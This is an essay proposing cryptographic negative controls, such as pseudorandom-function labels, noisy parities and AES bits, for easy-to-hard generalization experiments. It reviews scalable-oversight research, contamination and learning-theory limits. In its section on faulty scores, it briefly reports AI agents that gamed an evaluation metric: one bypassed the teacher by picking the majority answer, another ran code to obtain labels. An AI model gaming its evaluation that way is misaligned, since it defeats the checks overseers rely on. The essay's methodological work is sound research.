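# Negative controls for easy-to-hard generalization experiments, built from pseudorandom and cryptographic tasks

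## Easy-to-hard experiments and what a negative control adds

Easy-to-hard generalization is the improvement a machine-learning model shows on hard problems after training only on easy ones. Researchers measure it by training a model on easy problems with reliable answers and then testing it on harder problems of the same general kind. A negative control is a version of the experiment in which the model should not improve, because nothing it can compute from the easy problems helps predict the hard answers. If its score rises anyway, something other than easy-to-hard generalization must be the cause. Cryptography can supply tasks for these controls because it has functions that are simple to compute with a secret key but look random without it. The ingredients come from cryptography, learning theory, epidemiology and machine-learning evaluation, and each has a track record in its own field,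 but combining them is a proposal.

### Supervising work that people cannot check

Developers steer language models largely by having people rate outputs and then reinforcing the ones rated highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a future model that writes a million lines of very complicated code, which no human could reliably judge for safety or for faithfulness to the user's instructions. That scenario has since come closer, and *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) points to the vast amounts of code that models already produce. Experts also make mistakes on much smaller problems. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that physicists who have a PhD or are working towards one get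 as many as 40% of sufficiently specialised physics questions wrong.

Easy-to-hard generalization would ease the general difficulty, which researchers call scalable oversight, a good deal. If training on problems that people can check also improves a model on problems they cannot, nobody has to label the latter. But a team that relies on this has, by assumption, no answers to check for failures. Its confidence rests on earlier experiments with problems whose answers are known, so it matters a great deal whether those experiments measured what they seemed to.

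### The three-arm experiment

Hase and colleagues gave the experiment what has become its standard form. Three versions, or arms, start from the same pretrained model and face the same hard test questions. In the first the model gets no training and simply answers (a "zero-shot" test). In the second it trains on easy problems, and in the third on an equal number of hard problems with correct labels, which serves as a ceiling. The summary statistic is the Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR):

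SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

Each term is accuracy on the hard test questions. Suppose a model scores 40% with no training, 52% after easy training and 55% after hard training. The SGR is then 12/15, so easy training produced 80% of the gain from hard training. The ratio doesn't measure the size of the gain. Scores of 40%, 42% and 42.5% also give 80%, although easy training improved accuracy by only two points. If hard training gains nothing, the ratio is undefined.

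Hase and colleagues ran the design on four question-answering datasets: ARC (grade-school science), high-school and college science and mathematics questions from MMLU, StrategyQA (yes/no trivia that require combining several facts) and GSM8k (mathematical word problems). They sorted questions into easy and hard by human measures, such as grade level, expert rating and number of reasoning steps, and by one measure based on models' errors. They either put eight or ten solved examples in the model's prompt or fitted a small classifier or a small set of extra weights to 160 examples. With Llama-2-70b, an open model from 2023, the SGR usually fell between 70% and 100%. It was lower when the difference in difficulty was larger. On college questions, the SGR was 74% with eighth-grade science examples and 57% with third-grade ones.

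Ten grade-school questions cannot teach a model college physics. The researchers instead propose that easy examples elicit knowledge the model acquired in pretraining, in a way that depends little on difficulty. They also checked whether the examples merely demonstrate the answer format. Prompts with trivially simple questions in the right format did not account for the results, since accuracy still varied with the difficulty of the examples. This check is a kind of control, but it addresses only one alternative explanation.

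### Later results

The finding has not held in every case. Burns and colleagues had already reported a failure in an appendix on chess. They fine-tuned models on puzzles rated easy for humans, with Elo cutoffs between 800 and 1300. The models improved on the test set as a whole, but on puzzles rated 2000 or more they did no better than without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

The most systematic challenge comes from Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, who distrusted human ratings of difficulty and let models set the scale. Their tool was item response theory, which testing agencies use to estimate the difficulty of exam questions and the ability of students together. In its simplest version, a student of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

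1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

so that the chance is one half when ability equals difficulty. Here the students were language models, between about 4,350 and 5,870 of them per dataset, whose results the researchers collected from a public leaderboard. They sorted each of six datasets into ten equal bins from easiest to hardest, fine-tuned a model on one bin at a time, and tested it on the other nine.

Transfer was strongest between neighbouring bins and weakened as the gap between bins grew. At larger gaps, the trained model sometimes did worse than the untrained one. ARC showed almost no gain anywhere. On GSM8k, the Qwen models gained moderately and the Llama models mostly did not. Some comparisons must be noisy, because each ARC bin is a tenth of the dataset and has only 117 questions. But the pattern recurred across seven models and also on MMLU-Pro, which has about 1,200 questions per bin.

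The disagreement is partly about what "hard" means. Kordi and colleagues found that human ratings barely match what is difficult for models, so a set that people call hard may contain many questions that are easy for models. The studies' different measures may also contribute. A high SGR requires only that easy training do nearly as well as hard training, even if neither improves the model much, whereas Kordi and colleagues report the raw change from the untrained model. Their models had also been through instruction tuning, a stage of training that may already elicit much of what a few easy examples would elicit from a base model like Llama-2-70b. Nobody has yet separated these possible explanations.

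Work from 2026 suggests that the training method matters too. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on easy planning problems improved Qwen models on hard ones with every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, the method Kordi and colleagues used. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) reports that a small model trained by reinforcement learning on the three easier levels of a mathematics benchmark scored 29.0% on level 4, compared with 12.5% after training on all five levels. It included a comparison run on a random subset of the same size to rule out the amount of data as the reason. But *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), which trained models on feedback from a stronger teacher model, found that models trained on only very easy or only very hard problems generally did worse than those trained on a mix.

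### What else could raise the score

If an experiment shows a gain, the interesting explanation is that the model learned a method from the easy problems and applied it to the hard ones. The gain could also come from elicitation, which may be just as useful in practice but can bring out only what the model learned in pretraining.

Burns and colleagues worry about this limit, which they call "pretraining leakage". Pretraining text is full of human answers to human questions, and it very likely included simple science questions much like those in their tests, in some form. That could make the relevant abilities artificially easy to bring out. A model with superhuman knowledge would have no such record of superhuman answers to draw on, so today's results may overstate later success. They avoided this problem in one experiment by using image models that had never seen a classification label in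 pretraining. A weak image classifier with 56.6% accuracy supplied the labels. The best student trained on those labels reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% for the same student trained on correct labels. Some transfer therefore occurs without this kind of leakage, though the experiment tested transfer from weak labels to a stronger student, which is related to easy-to-hard transfer but not the same.

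Contamination is a simpler explanation, in which the test questions or close variants were in the pretraining data and the model recalls the answers. Neither Hase and colleagues nor Kordi and colleagues could rule this out for their datasets.

A leaky split lets information pass between an experiment's training and test sets. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) gives the medical example of images from one patient appearing in both sets. An easy-to-hard split would leak in the same way if two versions of one word problem were assigned different difficulty levels.

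The score itself may also be faulty. On StrategyQA, always giving the more common of the two answers earns 53.9%, so anyone who takes 50% as chance will credit the model with 3.9 points that require no skill. Anthropic found more blatant cases when it had AI agents try to improve a score closely related to the SGR, which measures how much a strong model gains from a weak teacher. On mathematics tasks, one agent bypassed the teacher and had the strong model always pick the most common answer, which was usually right. On a coding task, an agent ran the code to get the correct label. Anthropic detected and disqualified both. All three cases involve a shortcut, which is a pattern that the learner can compute with its available resources and that predicts the answer better than chance without the intended solution.

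### Negative and positive controls

Epidemiologists have similar trouble separating causes when they study a treatment without full control over who receives it. One of their remedies is the negative control outcome, which *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* defines as an outcome that the treatment cannot plausibly affect. Any association between the treatment and this outcome must therefore come from bias. The control outcome has to be open to the same bias as the real one, or finding no association is only weak evidence that the main result is unbiased. Economists and political scientists run placebo tests on the same principle, and *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* treats the two methods as closely related.

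A reinforcement learning experiment described in *Checking the Checkers* (2026) comes close to having a negative control. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on a standard mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Without the random-reward run, an experimenter would have credited all 29.1 points to the correct rewards. Researchers still dispute why random rewards helped. Contamination is one possible explanation, and in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), random rewards gave the same model little or no stable improvement on freshly generated arithmetic.

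Random rewards remove the information from the training signal, but the test questions are still ordinary mathematics. A pretrained model can already answer many of them, so its expected score isn't known in advance. A cryptographic control removes the connection between the training problems and the test answers, so the expected score is chance.

Suppose an experimenter keeps a set of easy and hard four-option science questions but uses a pseudorandom function to choose which option counts as correct for each. A pseudorandom function is fixed by a secret random key, and no efficient algorithm can tell its outputs from random ones without that key. A learner that predicted the answers to unseen questions better than chance would be telling them apart, a point that *Information Loss Is All You Need* (2026) makes for keyed functions in general. A model trained on the easy questions with their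 reassigned answers should therefore score 25% on the hard ones, the same as chance.

If the model scores 35% on a four-option control, where chance is 25%, the experimenter needs to find out why. Some questions may appear in both the training and test sets, which would let the model reuse memorized answers because the function always returns the same answer for the same question. The script that builds the prompts may also be marking the correct option. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) suggests reporting the result as an effective number of options, which is one divided by the control's accuracy. An accuracy of 35% gives about 2.9 effective options instead of four.

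We should expect chance performance only if the learner's computation is limited. With unlimited computation, it could try every key until one reproduced the training answers. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, too many to try in practice, but the claim still depends on a compute budget. That budget covers all the computation available to the learner, including pretraining, fine-tuning, reasoning at test time and tools. Anthropic's coding agent illustrates why tools belong in the budget.

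A score at chance could also mean that the training run was broken. A positive control, a condition in which the effect should appear, helps rule this out. Here it might keep the same questions and format but use a rule simple enough to learn, such as "the longest option is correct". *CleanScore* (2026), a method for detecting contamination, used both kinds of control. Its test run trained a small model on a clean mixture, on related arithmetic practice, and on mixtures that deliberately included test items or paraphrases of them. The analysis plan, fixed beforehand, required the planted items to produce a visible signal and the controls to behave as expected before the method was applied to a real benchmark.

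*Negative controls*, a methodological article from epidemiology, warns that a negative control can flag a bias that the main study does not have, or miss one that it does, for instance when two biases cancel. A score of 25% on the keyed science test would not rule out elicitation or contamination of the original benchmark. A model that had memorised the original answers would gain nothing from them, because the key has replaced them. *Negative controls and how to use them* therefore advises researchers to write down in advance which bias they expect a control to detect and in which direction. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) also assigns a separate control to each rival explanation of a high score.

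### Existing studies

As of early December 2026, no published easy-to-hard study appears to include a cryptographic negative control. In theoretical work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) does use a question that no model can answer, decrypting a message without the key, as a stylised case in which a language model must err. Random relabelling is an older practice. Hewitt and Liang introduced "control tasks" in 2019 for probes, the small classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal activations. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies these tasks to grammar by giving each word a random part of speech that it keeps throughout. A probe that does well on this has memorised words, so researchers subtract its control score from its score on the real task. The random labels are meant to be learnable, at least for words seen in training, so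 the task measures how well a probe can memorise and needs no secret key.

The closest thing to such a control in the easy-to-hard literature is a set of stress tests by Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Their baselines include prompts with randomly labelled examples and probes that point in a random direction. They also built a dataset of "impossible tasks", which mixes correct and incorrect solutions to mathematical word problems with political value statements that have no correct label. A good method should give confident scores to the solutions and uncertain scores to the political statements. Some methods separated correct from incorrect solutions well, but none gave suitably uncertain scores to the political statements. For every easy-to-hard or unsupervised method, the mathematics accounted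 for less than 60% of the spread in scores, where 50% would mean that the mathematics and the politics contributed equally.

That tests confidence. It cannot test transfer, because a political value statement has no right answer and so there is no accuracy to compare with chance. Canavan and colleagues also acknowledge that the two kinds of item look so different that some methods separated them by source dataset. A keyed task avoids both problems because every item has a definite answer that the experimenter can compute, and the items can look exactly like those in the experiment under test.

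## What can be proved about a task without shortcuts

The source of the labels determines how firmly an experimenter can establish that the training labels are useless for predicting the test labels. If the labels are coin flips, the guarantee holds even for learners with unlimited computation. If they come from a pseudorandom function, it holds for every learner within a compute budget, as long as an unproved assumption is true. Results about gradient descent need no such assumption, but they cover only some ways of learning, and a language model that can write and run code can use others.

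### Labels that no computation can predict

The simplest control labels each question by a coin flip, or by two flips if there are four options. The flips for test questions are independent of those for training questions, so any prediction is right with probability one half (or one quarter), however powerful the learner. The experimenter only has to store a table of the labels, which takes 2,400 bits for 1,200 four-option questions. The flips need a physical source of randomness, because ordinary software produces "random" numbers by stretching a short seed with a fixed rule, and neural networks have learned to predict some generators of this kind.

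Easy-to-hard experiments test whether a model learns a rule, but a table of coin flips contains none. Some families of functions have a rule and keep the guarantee for a limited number of inputs. A family is t-wise independent if, for a randomly chosen member, the values at any t different inputs are independent and uniformly distributed.

Take the polynomials f(x) = a + bx + cx² modulo 101, where only the remainder after division by 101 counts, and draw a, b and c at random from 0 to 100. These three numbers are the key. Suppose a learner sees f(1) = 5 and f(2) = 17. Subtracting one equation from the other gives b = 12 − 3c, which in turn gives a = 2c − 7, so

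f(3) = a + 3b + 9c = 29 + 2c (mod 101)

The two known values do not constrain c, and as c runs from 0 to 100, 2c takes every remainder exactly once. All 101 values of f(3) are therefore equally likely, so even a learner that has checked all 1,030,301 possible keys can do no better than guess.

Now suppose the learner also sees that f(3) = 37. Then c = 4, b = 0 and a = 1, and every other value follows. The learner needn't solve for the key, because every polynomial of this kind satisfies f(4) = f(1) − 3f(2) + 3f(3), which here gives 65. The guarantee therefore holds for exactly as many values as the key has coefficients. Bogdanov and Rosen use polynomials in their survey *Pseudorandom Functions* to show that a family can look perfectly random to anyone who sees q values and be easy to predict after that.

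The experimenter therefore has to choose t based on the number of training labels. If the learner sees n labels, t ≥ n + 1 makes each test label independent of all of them, so every prediction is right with chance probability. By linearity of expectation, the expected accuracy on the whole test is exactly chance, even when the test labels depend on one another.

That expectation is an average over keys, and a single run can be far from it. In the example, where n is 2 and t is 3, a learner could pick one of the 101 polynomials that fit the two known values and answer every test question from it. Two different polynomials of degree at most 2 that agree at x = 1 and x = 2 agree nowhere else. This learner therefore gets every test question right with probability 1/101, which would look like perfect generalization, and every one wrong otherwise. Its expected accuracy is still 1/101, which is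 chance.

Raising t to n + 2 prevents this. Any two test labels are then independent given the training labels, so the score has the same variance as it would if all the labels were uniformly random and fully independent. For N questions with m options each, the variance of the accuracy is (1/m)(1 − 1/m)/N. With 1,200 four-option questions, the standard deviation is 1.25 percentage points. Matching the whole distribution of scores, and not only its mean and variance, requires t ≥ n + N.

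Labels with t-wise independence require little storage. Bogdanov and Rosen note that for labels of ℓ bits, the key must have at least tℓ bits. Hase and colleagues fine-tuned on 160 examples, which would call for t = 162 and, with four options, a key of at least 324 bits. The usual construction takes somewhat more, and it uses a number system of 2ᵏ elements instead of the integers modulo 101, because 101 doesn't divide evenly into four classes. One class would get 26 of the remainders and the others 25 each, so always answering with the largest class would score 25.7%. Even with a million training labels, the key would fit into a few megabytes.

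The experimenter gives up any chance that an ideal learner could succeed, because the training labels contain too little information to determine the key. In an ordinary easy-to-hard experiment, one hopes that the easy problems do determine the method. A function with a short key is closer to that situation. Each binary label rules out about half of the remaining keys, so a little more than 128 labels are enough to determine a 128-bit key, and the only remaining difficulty is computing it.

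### Labels that no learner within a budget can predict

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali (1983), in *How to Construct Random Functions*, turned that obstacle into the formal definition of a pseudorandom function. Each key s gives a function F_s that is quick to compute, and a game defines the security of the whole family. An algorithm, the distinguisher, can query a box for the output on any input x. The box contains either F_s, with s drawn at random, or a truly random function R. The distinguisher may choose each query in light of earlier answers, and at the end it outputs 1 or 0. The family is (T, δ)-pseudorandom if every distinguisher D of size at most T satisfies

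|Pr[D outputs 1 given F_s] − Pr[D outputs 1 given R]| ≤ δ

The left-hand side is the distinguisher's advantage. Size means the number of logic gates in a circuit that carries out the algorithm, which is roughly the amount of computation.

Predicting new labels is one way of telling the two apart, and a short proof shows how well it works. Suppose a learner trains on n labelled questions and then predicts the binary label of a new question correctly with probability 1/2 + ε. This learner yields a distinguisher:

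1. Query the box for the labels of the n training questions.
2. Train the learner on them and have it predict the label of a question outside the training set.
3. Query the box for that question's actual label.
4. Output 1 if the prediction matches the label, and 0 if it doesn't.

If the box contains F_s, the learner faces the same task as in the experiment, so the distinguisher outputs 1 with probability 1/2 + ε. If the box contains R, the new label is a fair coin flip independent of the training labels, so the distinguisher outputs 1 with probability 1/2. Its advantage is therefore ε. The distinguisher needs only slightly more computation than the learner. So if the family is (T, δ)-pseudorandom, no learner whose computation is at most T minus this small overhead can have accuracy above 1/2 + δ.

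The test question must be one the learner hasn't seen. Bogdanov and Rosen prove a version in which the test question is a random k-bit input that the learner may already have seen, and they subtract a term for that possibility. The term is negligible for long random inputs but can be large for a real dataset. If an experimenter trained on 160 of 1,200 questions and then drew test questions from all 1,200, about 13% would be repeats. A learner that memorized the training answers and guessed on the rest would then score about 57% on binary labels.

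The same argument applies to a complete test. The distinguisher queries the labels of 1,200 four-option test questions and outputs 1 if the learner gets at least 30% of them right. With truly random labels, the probability of this is less than 1 in 10,000. With pseudorandom labels, it is at most δ higher. A score reliably below chance would also violate the definition of pseudorandomness, since a distinguisher could instead output 1 when the predictions are wrong.

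Because the distinguisher chooses its own queries, the guarantee holds for any split into easy and hard, even if the training questions are the simplest in the dataset and the test questions the most difficult. A weak pseudorandom function doesn't give this guarantee, because it is secure only if the inputs are uniformly random. Bogdanov and Rosen describe a candidate by Blum, Furst, Kearns and Lipton that takes the majority vote of one small secret set of input bits and combines it with the parity (odd or even) of another. The best known algorithms for learning it from random inputs take more than polynomial time, but a learner that can choose its inputs can learn it efficiently. Easy questions are seldom a uniform sample, and they may include the inputs that such a learner would choose. For a parity function, for example, an input with a single 1 reveals one bit of the key.

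Nobody has proved that pseudorandom functions exist. Goldreich and colleagues showed how to build one if there is a generator that stretches a random string into one twice as long that still looks random. Their construction places the key s at the root of a binary tree and applies the generator to it. The left half of the output goes to the left branch and the right half to the right branch, and the generator is applied again to each half. Each bit of the input x determines whether to go left or right at one level, and the string at the end of the path is F_s(x). For a 128-bit input, this takes 128 applications of the generator, although the tree has 2¹²⁸ endpoints.

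Later work built such generators from any one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. Pseudorandom functions therefore exist exactly when one-way functions do. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify ‘Master Problem’ Underlying All Cryptography* gives multiplication as a candidate. Multiplying 6,547 by 7,079 is easy, but finding the prime factors of the product, 46,346,213, takes more work, and nobody knows an efficient method for much larger numbers. Nobody has proved that any candidate in use is one-way. Such a proof would also settle whether P equals NP, a major open problem in mathematics, because pseudorandom functions can exist only if P and NP differ. Anyone can quickly check a proposed key against the training labels, so if P equalled NP, finding a key that passes the check would be efficient too.

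"Provably secure" therefore means secure if the underlying assumption holds, because anyone who could predict the labels could also break that assumption. Many practical functions have no such proof. For example, no proof ties the security of AES, the standard cipher an experimenter would probably use to compute the labels, to a simpler problem. Researchers trust it because many attempts to break it have failed. That is evidence, but they had similar confidence in some of the hardness assumptions that were broken in 2026. Where a proof exists, it covers only what the learner gets from the questions and training labels, so it doesn't rule out leaks such as a script that accidentally marks the correct option.

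### Hard problems with an easy bit

A problem can be hard to solve in full even though part of its answer is easy to find. This is a risk for experimenters who choose a task based on a famous hard problem over one with arbitrary-looking labels.

The Diffie–Hellman problem is a good example. It uses a large prime p and a number g whose powers modulo p run through everything from 1 to p − 1. Someone picks secret exponents a and b and publishes gᵃ and gᵇ modulo p. The problem is to find gᵃᵇ modulo p, and nobody knows an efficient way to do this for suitable large primes. A control might show the model gᵃ and gᵇ and ask for the quadratic character of gᵃᵇ, meaning whether it is a square modulo p. Exactly half of the numbers from 1 to p − 1 are squares modulo p, so the experimenter might expect a score of 50%.

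A model that always answers "yes" will score about 75%, because the squares are the even powers of g, and ab is even unless a and b are both odd. A model that applies Euler's criterion will score 100%. Under this criterion, which the notes *Quadratic Residues* derive in a few lines, raising gᵃ to the power (p − 1)/2 gives 1 if a is even and −1 if a is odd. Doing the same with gᵇ shows whether b is even, and the two results together determine the answer.

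With p = 11, g = 2, a = 3 and b = 4, the model is given gᵃ = 8 and gᵇ = 5 modulo 11. Since 8⁵ is −1 and 5⁵ is 1 modulo 11, a is odd and b is even. So ab is even, and gᵃᵇ must be a square. Its value is 4, which is 2², but this can be worked out to be a square without finding a, b or gᵃᵇ.

Trevisan (2009) raised the problem in an email about a book's definition of a related task, telling gᵃᵇ from a random power of g. Since gᵃᵇ is a square with probability 3/4 and a random power is a square with probability 1/2, an efficient test for squares can tell them apart. Trevisan fixes this by choosing p = 2p′ + 1, where p′ is also prime, and a g whose powers are exactly the squares. Every value is then a square, so the test no longer distinguishes them. Trevisan calls this version of the task "plausibly hard". Assuming that it is hard is a stronger assumption than assuming that gᵃᵇ is hard to find,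 because anyone who could find gᵃᵇ could also recognise it.

A hard-core bit offers a more general repair. It is a bit of information about x that no efficient algorithm, given f(x), can predict noticeably better than a coin flip. Goldreich and Levin proved that every one-way function has such a bit if the question also includes a random string r. The course notes *lecture 5* define it as

x · r = x₁r₁ + x₂r₂ + … + xₙrₙ (mod 2)

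It is the parity of the bits of x at the positions where r has a 1. If x is 1011 and r is 0110, only the second and third bits of x count. These are 0 and 1, so the parity is 1.

To see why this bit is hard to predict, suppose an algorithm could compute it for every r. If r has a single 1, in position i, the answer is the i-th bit of x. Repeating this for each position would recover all of x and so invert f, which no efficient algorithm can do if f is one-way.

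An algorithm that is right for only 80% of strings might be wrong on every string with a single 1. One can get around this by running it on a random string r and again on r with the i-th bit flipped. The two correct answers differ exactly when the i-th bit of x is 1. Each of the algorithm's answers is wrong 20% of the time, so comparing them gives the correct bit at least 60% of the time, and a majority vote over many random strings almost certainly gives the correct bit. Goldreich and Levin's proof handles algorithms that are right only slightly more than half the time, for which this comparison is too error-prone.

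For a control, the experimenter would pick x, show the model f(x) and r, and keep x · r as the label. The method also works with gᵃᵇ in place of x. Such a task has no long-term key, since every question has its own secret. Because f is public, the learner can pick values of x itself and generate as many labelled examples as it likes, so training examples that the experimenter drew in the same way add nothing that the learner couldn't have produced alone.

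### What gradient descent misses

Some tasks are hard for particular training methods but not for every algorithm. The standard example is learning a parity. The key is a secret subset of the d input positions, and the label indicates whether the input has an odd number of 1s in those positions. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a network with one hidden layer of 10d units, large enough to represent any parity. Its accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell as d grew, and at around d = 30 it did no better than chance within a reasonable time.

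They trace this to the gradient, which tells the training algorithm how to adjust each weight. With squared error, only one part of the gradient depends on which parity is the right one. It is the average, over all inputs, of the label (written as +1 or −1) times the sensitivity of the network's output to the weight. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, which makes them orthogonal, like perpendicular axes in a space with 2ᵈ dimensions. The squared components of a vector along perpendicular axes can't add up to more than its squared length. The sensitivity therefore has a fixed total to divide among 2ᵈ parities, and

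variance of the gradient ≤ G² / 2ᵈ

The variance measures how much the gradient changes from one parity to another, and G² bounds the average squared sensitivity of the output to the weights. At d = 30, the variance is at most about a billionth of G². This limit holds for every architecture, however deep or wide.

The same counting argument limits a broader class of methods, statistical-query algorithms. Each query returns the average over all the data of some quantity between −1 and 1, accurate to within a tolerance τ, and the algorithm has no access to individual examples. At most 1/τ² parities can change any such average by more than τ, so for all the others an uninformative answer is within the tolerance. With d = 100 and τ = 0.001, each query excludes at most a million of about 10³⁰ parities, so finding the right one could take about 10²⁴ queries. This bound is unconditional, but resistance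 to statistical queries is easy to achieve. Bogdanov and Rosen show that pairwise independence, the case t = 2, is enough to make a function look random to these algorithms.

Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear equations, finds the same key in a fraction of a second. Each noiseless example is a linear equation modulo 2 in the bits of the key. Suppose d = 3, and the inputs 110, 011 and 111 have the labels 1, 1 and 0. Then v₁ + v₂ = 1, v₂ + v₃ = 1 and v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 0. Subtracting the first equation from the third gives v₃ = 1. The second equation then gives v₂ = 0, and the first gives v₁ = 1. For d = 100, slightly more than 100 random examples and about a million elementary operations are enough. The statistical-query bound does not apply to this method because it combines individual examples exactly instead of averaging over them.

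Elimination fails when the labels are noisy, because it adds many equations together and the errors accumulate. If one label in ten is wrong, the sum of twenty labels is right only 50.6% of the time. The best algorithms that Bogdanov and Rosen cite for noisy parities take time nearly exponential in d. Nobody has proved that faster ones don't exist, so a control with noisy parities depends on the assumption that they don't.

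The parity results don't cover every form of gradient descent. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) points out that a small gradient variance doesn't prove that stochastic gradient descent fails on parities, because the right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from the gradients on a list of random inputs. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows how the limits of gradient descent depend on the batch size b, the number of examples averaged at each step, and on ρ, the size of the rounding error in the gradient. If b is less than 1/(8ρ), gradient descent on a suitable network can simulate any algorithm that learns from examples, including Gaussian elimination. If b is much larger than log(n)/ρ², where n is the number of input bits, gradient descent can learn only what statistical-query algorithms can. For example,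 with a rounding error of about a thousandth, gradient descent can simulate any algorithm that learns from examples if batches have up to about 125 examples, and it is certain to be limited to statistical queries only if they have several million.

The networks in these proofs are special constructions, and ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to discover Gaussian elimination. However, a language model can simply recognise the problem and write the elimination program. Noiseless parities may therefore be a reasonable control for a small network that starts from random weights, but not for a pretrained model with a code tool.

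### Fresh keys and concrete numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that parities are hard for gradient methods only because the subset is random. The problem is no longer hard if the subset is fixed and known in advance. For example, earlier researchers had solved the parity of all the input bits with a suitable network.

The definition of a pseudorandom function depends on timing in the same way, because the distinguisher is fixed before the key is drawn. In Bogdanov and Rosen's version, the distinguisher is a circuit that may have any information built into it, which cryptographers call advice. The advice can concern the whole family of functions but not the particular key, which doesn't exist yet. A pretrained model's weights are advice. If the experimenter freezes the model and then draws the key, the guarantee applies regardless of what the pretraining data contained, so the experimenter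 doesn't have to search that data.

The guarantee no longer holds if the key is older than the model. For any particular key, a small circuit with that key built in predicts every label. A model may have learned a key from a public code repository, or a table of labels from an earlier paper's appendix. Using true coin flips as labels doesn't prevent this, because a published table is as easy to memorise as any other text. The experimenter should therefore draw a fresh key for each new model, after settling the analysis plan, and keep it where neither the model nor its tools can reach it. The experimenter should also repeat the experiment with several keys, since the guarantee is about the average over keys and one key could be unlucky.

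Whether pretraining counts towards the compute budget depends on the version of the assumption. If the assumption is about circuits, T includes the size of the advice and the computation that uses it, but not the computation that produced it. If the assumption is about the running time of ordinary algorithms, the experimenter has to count pretraining as well.

The experimenter also needs actual values for T and δ, which much of theoretical cryptography doesn't provide because its results are often asymptotic. Under an asymptotic guarantee, the advantage of any polynomial-time algorithm eventually becomes smaller than 1 divided by any polynomial as the key grows. This gives no bound for a particular key length. For example, a function can be asymptotically secure even if an attack breaks it in n^(log₂ n) steps for an n-bit key, because that number of steps isn't polynomial. For a 128-bit key,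 the attack takes 128⁷ or about 560 trillion steps, which a single modern graphics processor can perform.

Proofs by reduction also guarantee less security than they assume. Suppose the generator in the tree construction is secure against 2⁸⁰ steps of computation. For 128-bit inputs, the theorem in Bogdanov and Rosen then covers only distinguishers of at most about 2³⁶ steps, or under 100 billion. The proof doesn't exclude larger attacks, though it doesn't show that any exist.

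A concrete statement usually starts from the best known attack instead. If that attack is trying keys one by one, a learner that can test 2⁹⁰ of them (about 10²⁷) finds a 128-bit key with probability 2⁻³⁸, less than one in 200 billion. Such an estimate holds only until someone finds a better attack. DES, a cipher from the 1970s, has a 56-bit key and so about 2⁵⁶ possible keys, but Biham and Shamir found an attack that needs 2⁴⁷ queries, and Matsui found one that needs 2⁴³. Bogdanov and Rosen report no significant weakness in AES, whose keys have at least 128 bits. An experimenter who uses AES can say that a model should score at chance unless the labels leaked or the model has a far better attack than any published.

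## Constructing easy and hard instances so that nothing carries over

A hard task can serve as a negative control only if the easy items don't help a model solve it. Easy items may reveal the secret behind the hard answers, or teach a method that also works on the hard items. To prevent this, an experimenter can give the hard items an unrelated rule, or make one problem larger until the method takes too much computation. Using the same key for easy and hard items usually fails. All three designs are only proposals for controls, but researchers have studied the weakness of the shared key in detail.

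### An unrelated rule for the hard items

The inputs are random 128-bit strings, written out as text. Strings that begin with 0 are easy, and the correct answer is their second bit. Strings that begin with 1 are hard, and the correct answer is the last bit of the string's AES encryption under a fresh key. The experimenter has the key, so they can compute every answer.

An untrained model should score 50% on the hard strings. A model trained on easy strings should get nearly all new easy strings right but still score 50% on the hard ones. Training on hard strings should also leave accuracy on hard strings at 50%, because AES labels look random to any learner within the budget. The SGR is then undefined, so the experimenter has to report plain accuracies.

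The easy-trained model has never seen a label made with the key. If a random key makes each hard label equally likely to be 0 or 1, the model's expected accuracy is therefore exactly 50%, however much it computes. This condition is much weaker than the security of AES, which matters for the hard-trained model and for keeping the score of a single run close to 50%.

An experimenter who wants a usable SGR can therefore replace AES with a rule that a model can learn from hard examples, such as the parity of a secret random subset of the bits. The easy-trained model still has an expected accuracy of 50%. The labels of any two different hard strings are independent, so the standard deviation of its accuracy on 1,000 questions is 1.6 points, the same as for coin flips. Given enough hard examples, a model that can run Gaussian elimination will find the subset and score 100%. The expected SGR is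 (50 − 50)/(100 − 50) = 0, and the hard-trained arm also serves as a positive control.

The drawback is that the easy and hard strings share only their format. In a real experiment, easy and hard problems call for similar reasoning, so an approach that a model learned on the easy problems is a reasonable one to try on the hard ones.

### One problem that grows

To keep the method the same, the experimenter can use one family of problems and make the hard items bigger. Each question has its own secret and contains enough information to determine the answer, so only the cost of the computation stops the learner. Three families suit this design:

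- **Factoring.** The question gives a number N, the product of two secret primes, and the difficulty grows with the number of digits.
- **Noisy linear equations.** The question gives many equations in the same unknowns, each slightly wrong. With the secret (3, 7) and arithmetic modulo 11, the expression 2s₁ + 5s₂ equals 8, and an error of 1 turns it into 9. The difficulty grows with the number of unknowns.
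- **Block ciphers.** AES scrambles its input in repeated rounds, ten of them for a 128-bit key. The question gives some inputs with their encryptions under a key that no other question uses, and asks for one bit of another encryption. The difficulty grows with the number of rounds.

The label must be chosen as carefully as in the Diffie–Hellman example. For factoring, it can be the Goldreich–Levin bit of the smaller prime factor, which makes chance accuracy 50%.

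All three arms should score 50% on the hard items, even if easy training brings the model close to 100% on the easy ones. This prediction holds only if solving the hard items takes more computation than the model has available, including through tools. A model that learns from 20-digit numbers to call a factoring program will also factor 60-digit numbers, which is real easy-to-hard generalization. Hard items of this smaller size therefore make a good positive control.

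### Planted solutions and trapdoors

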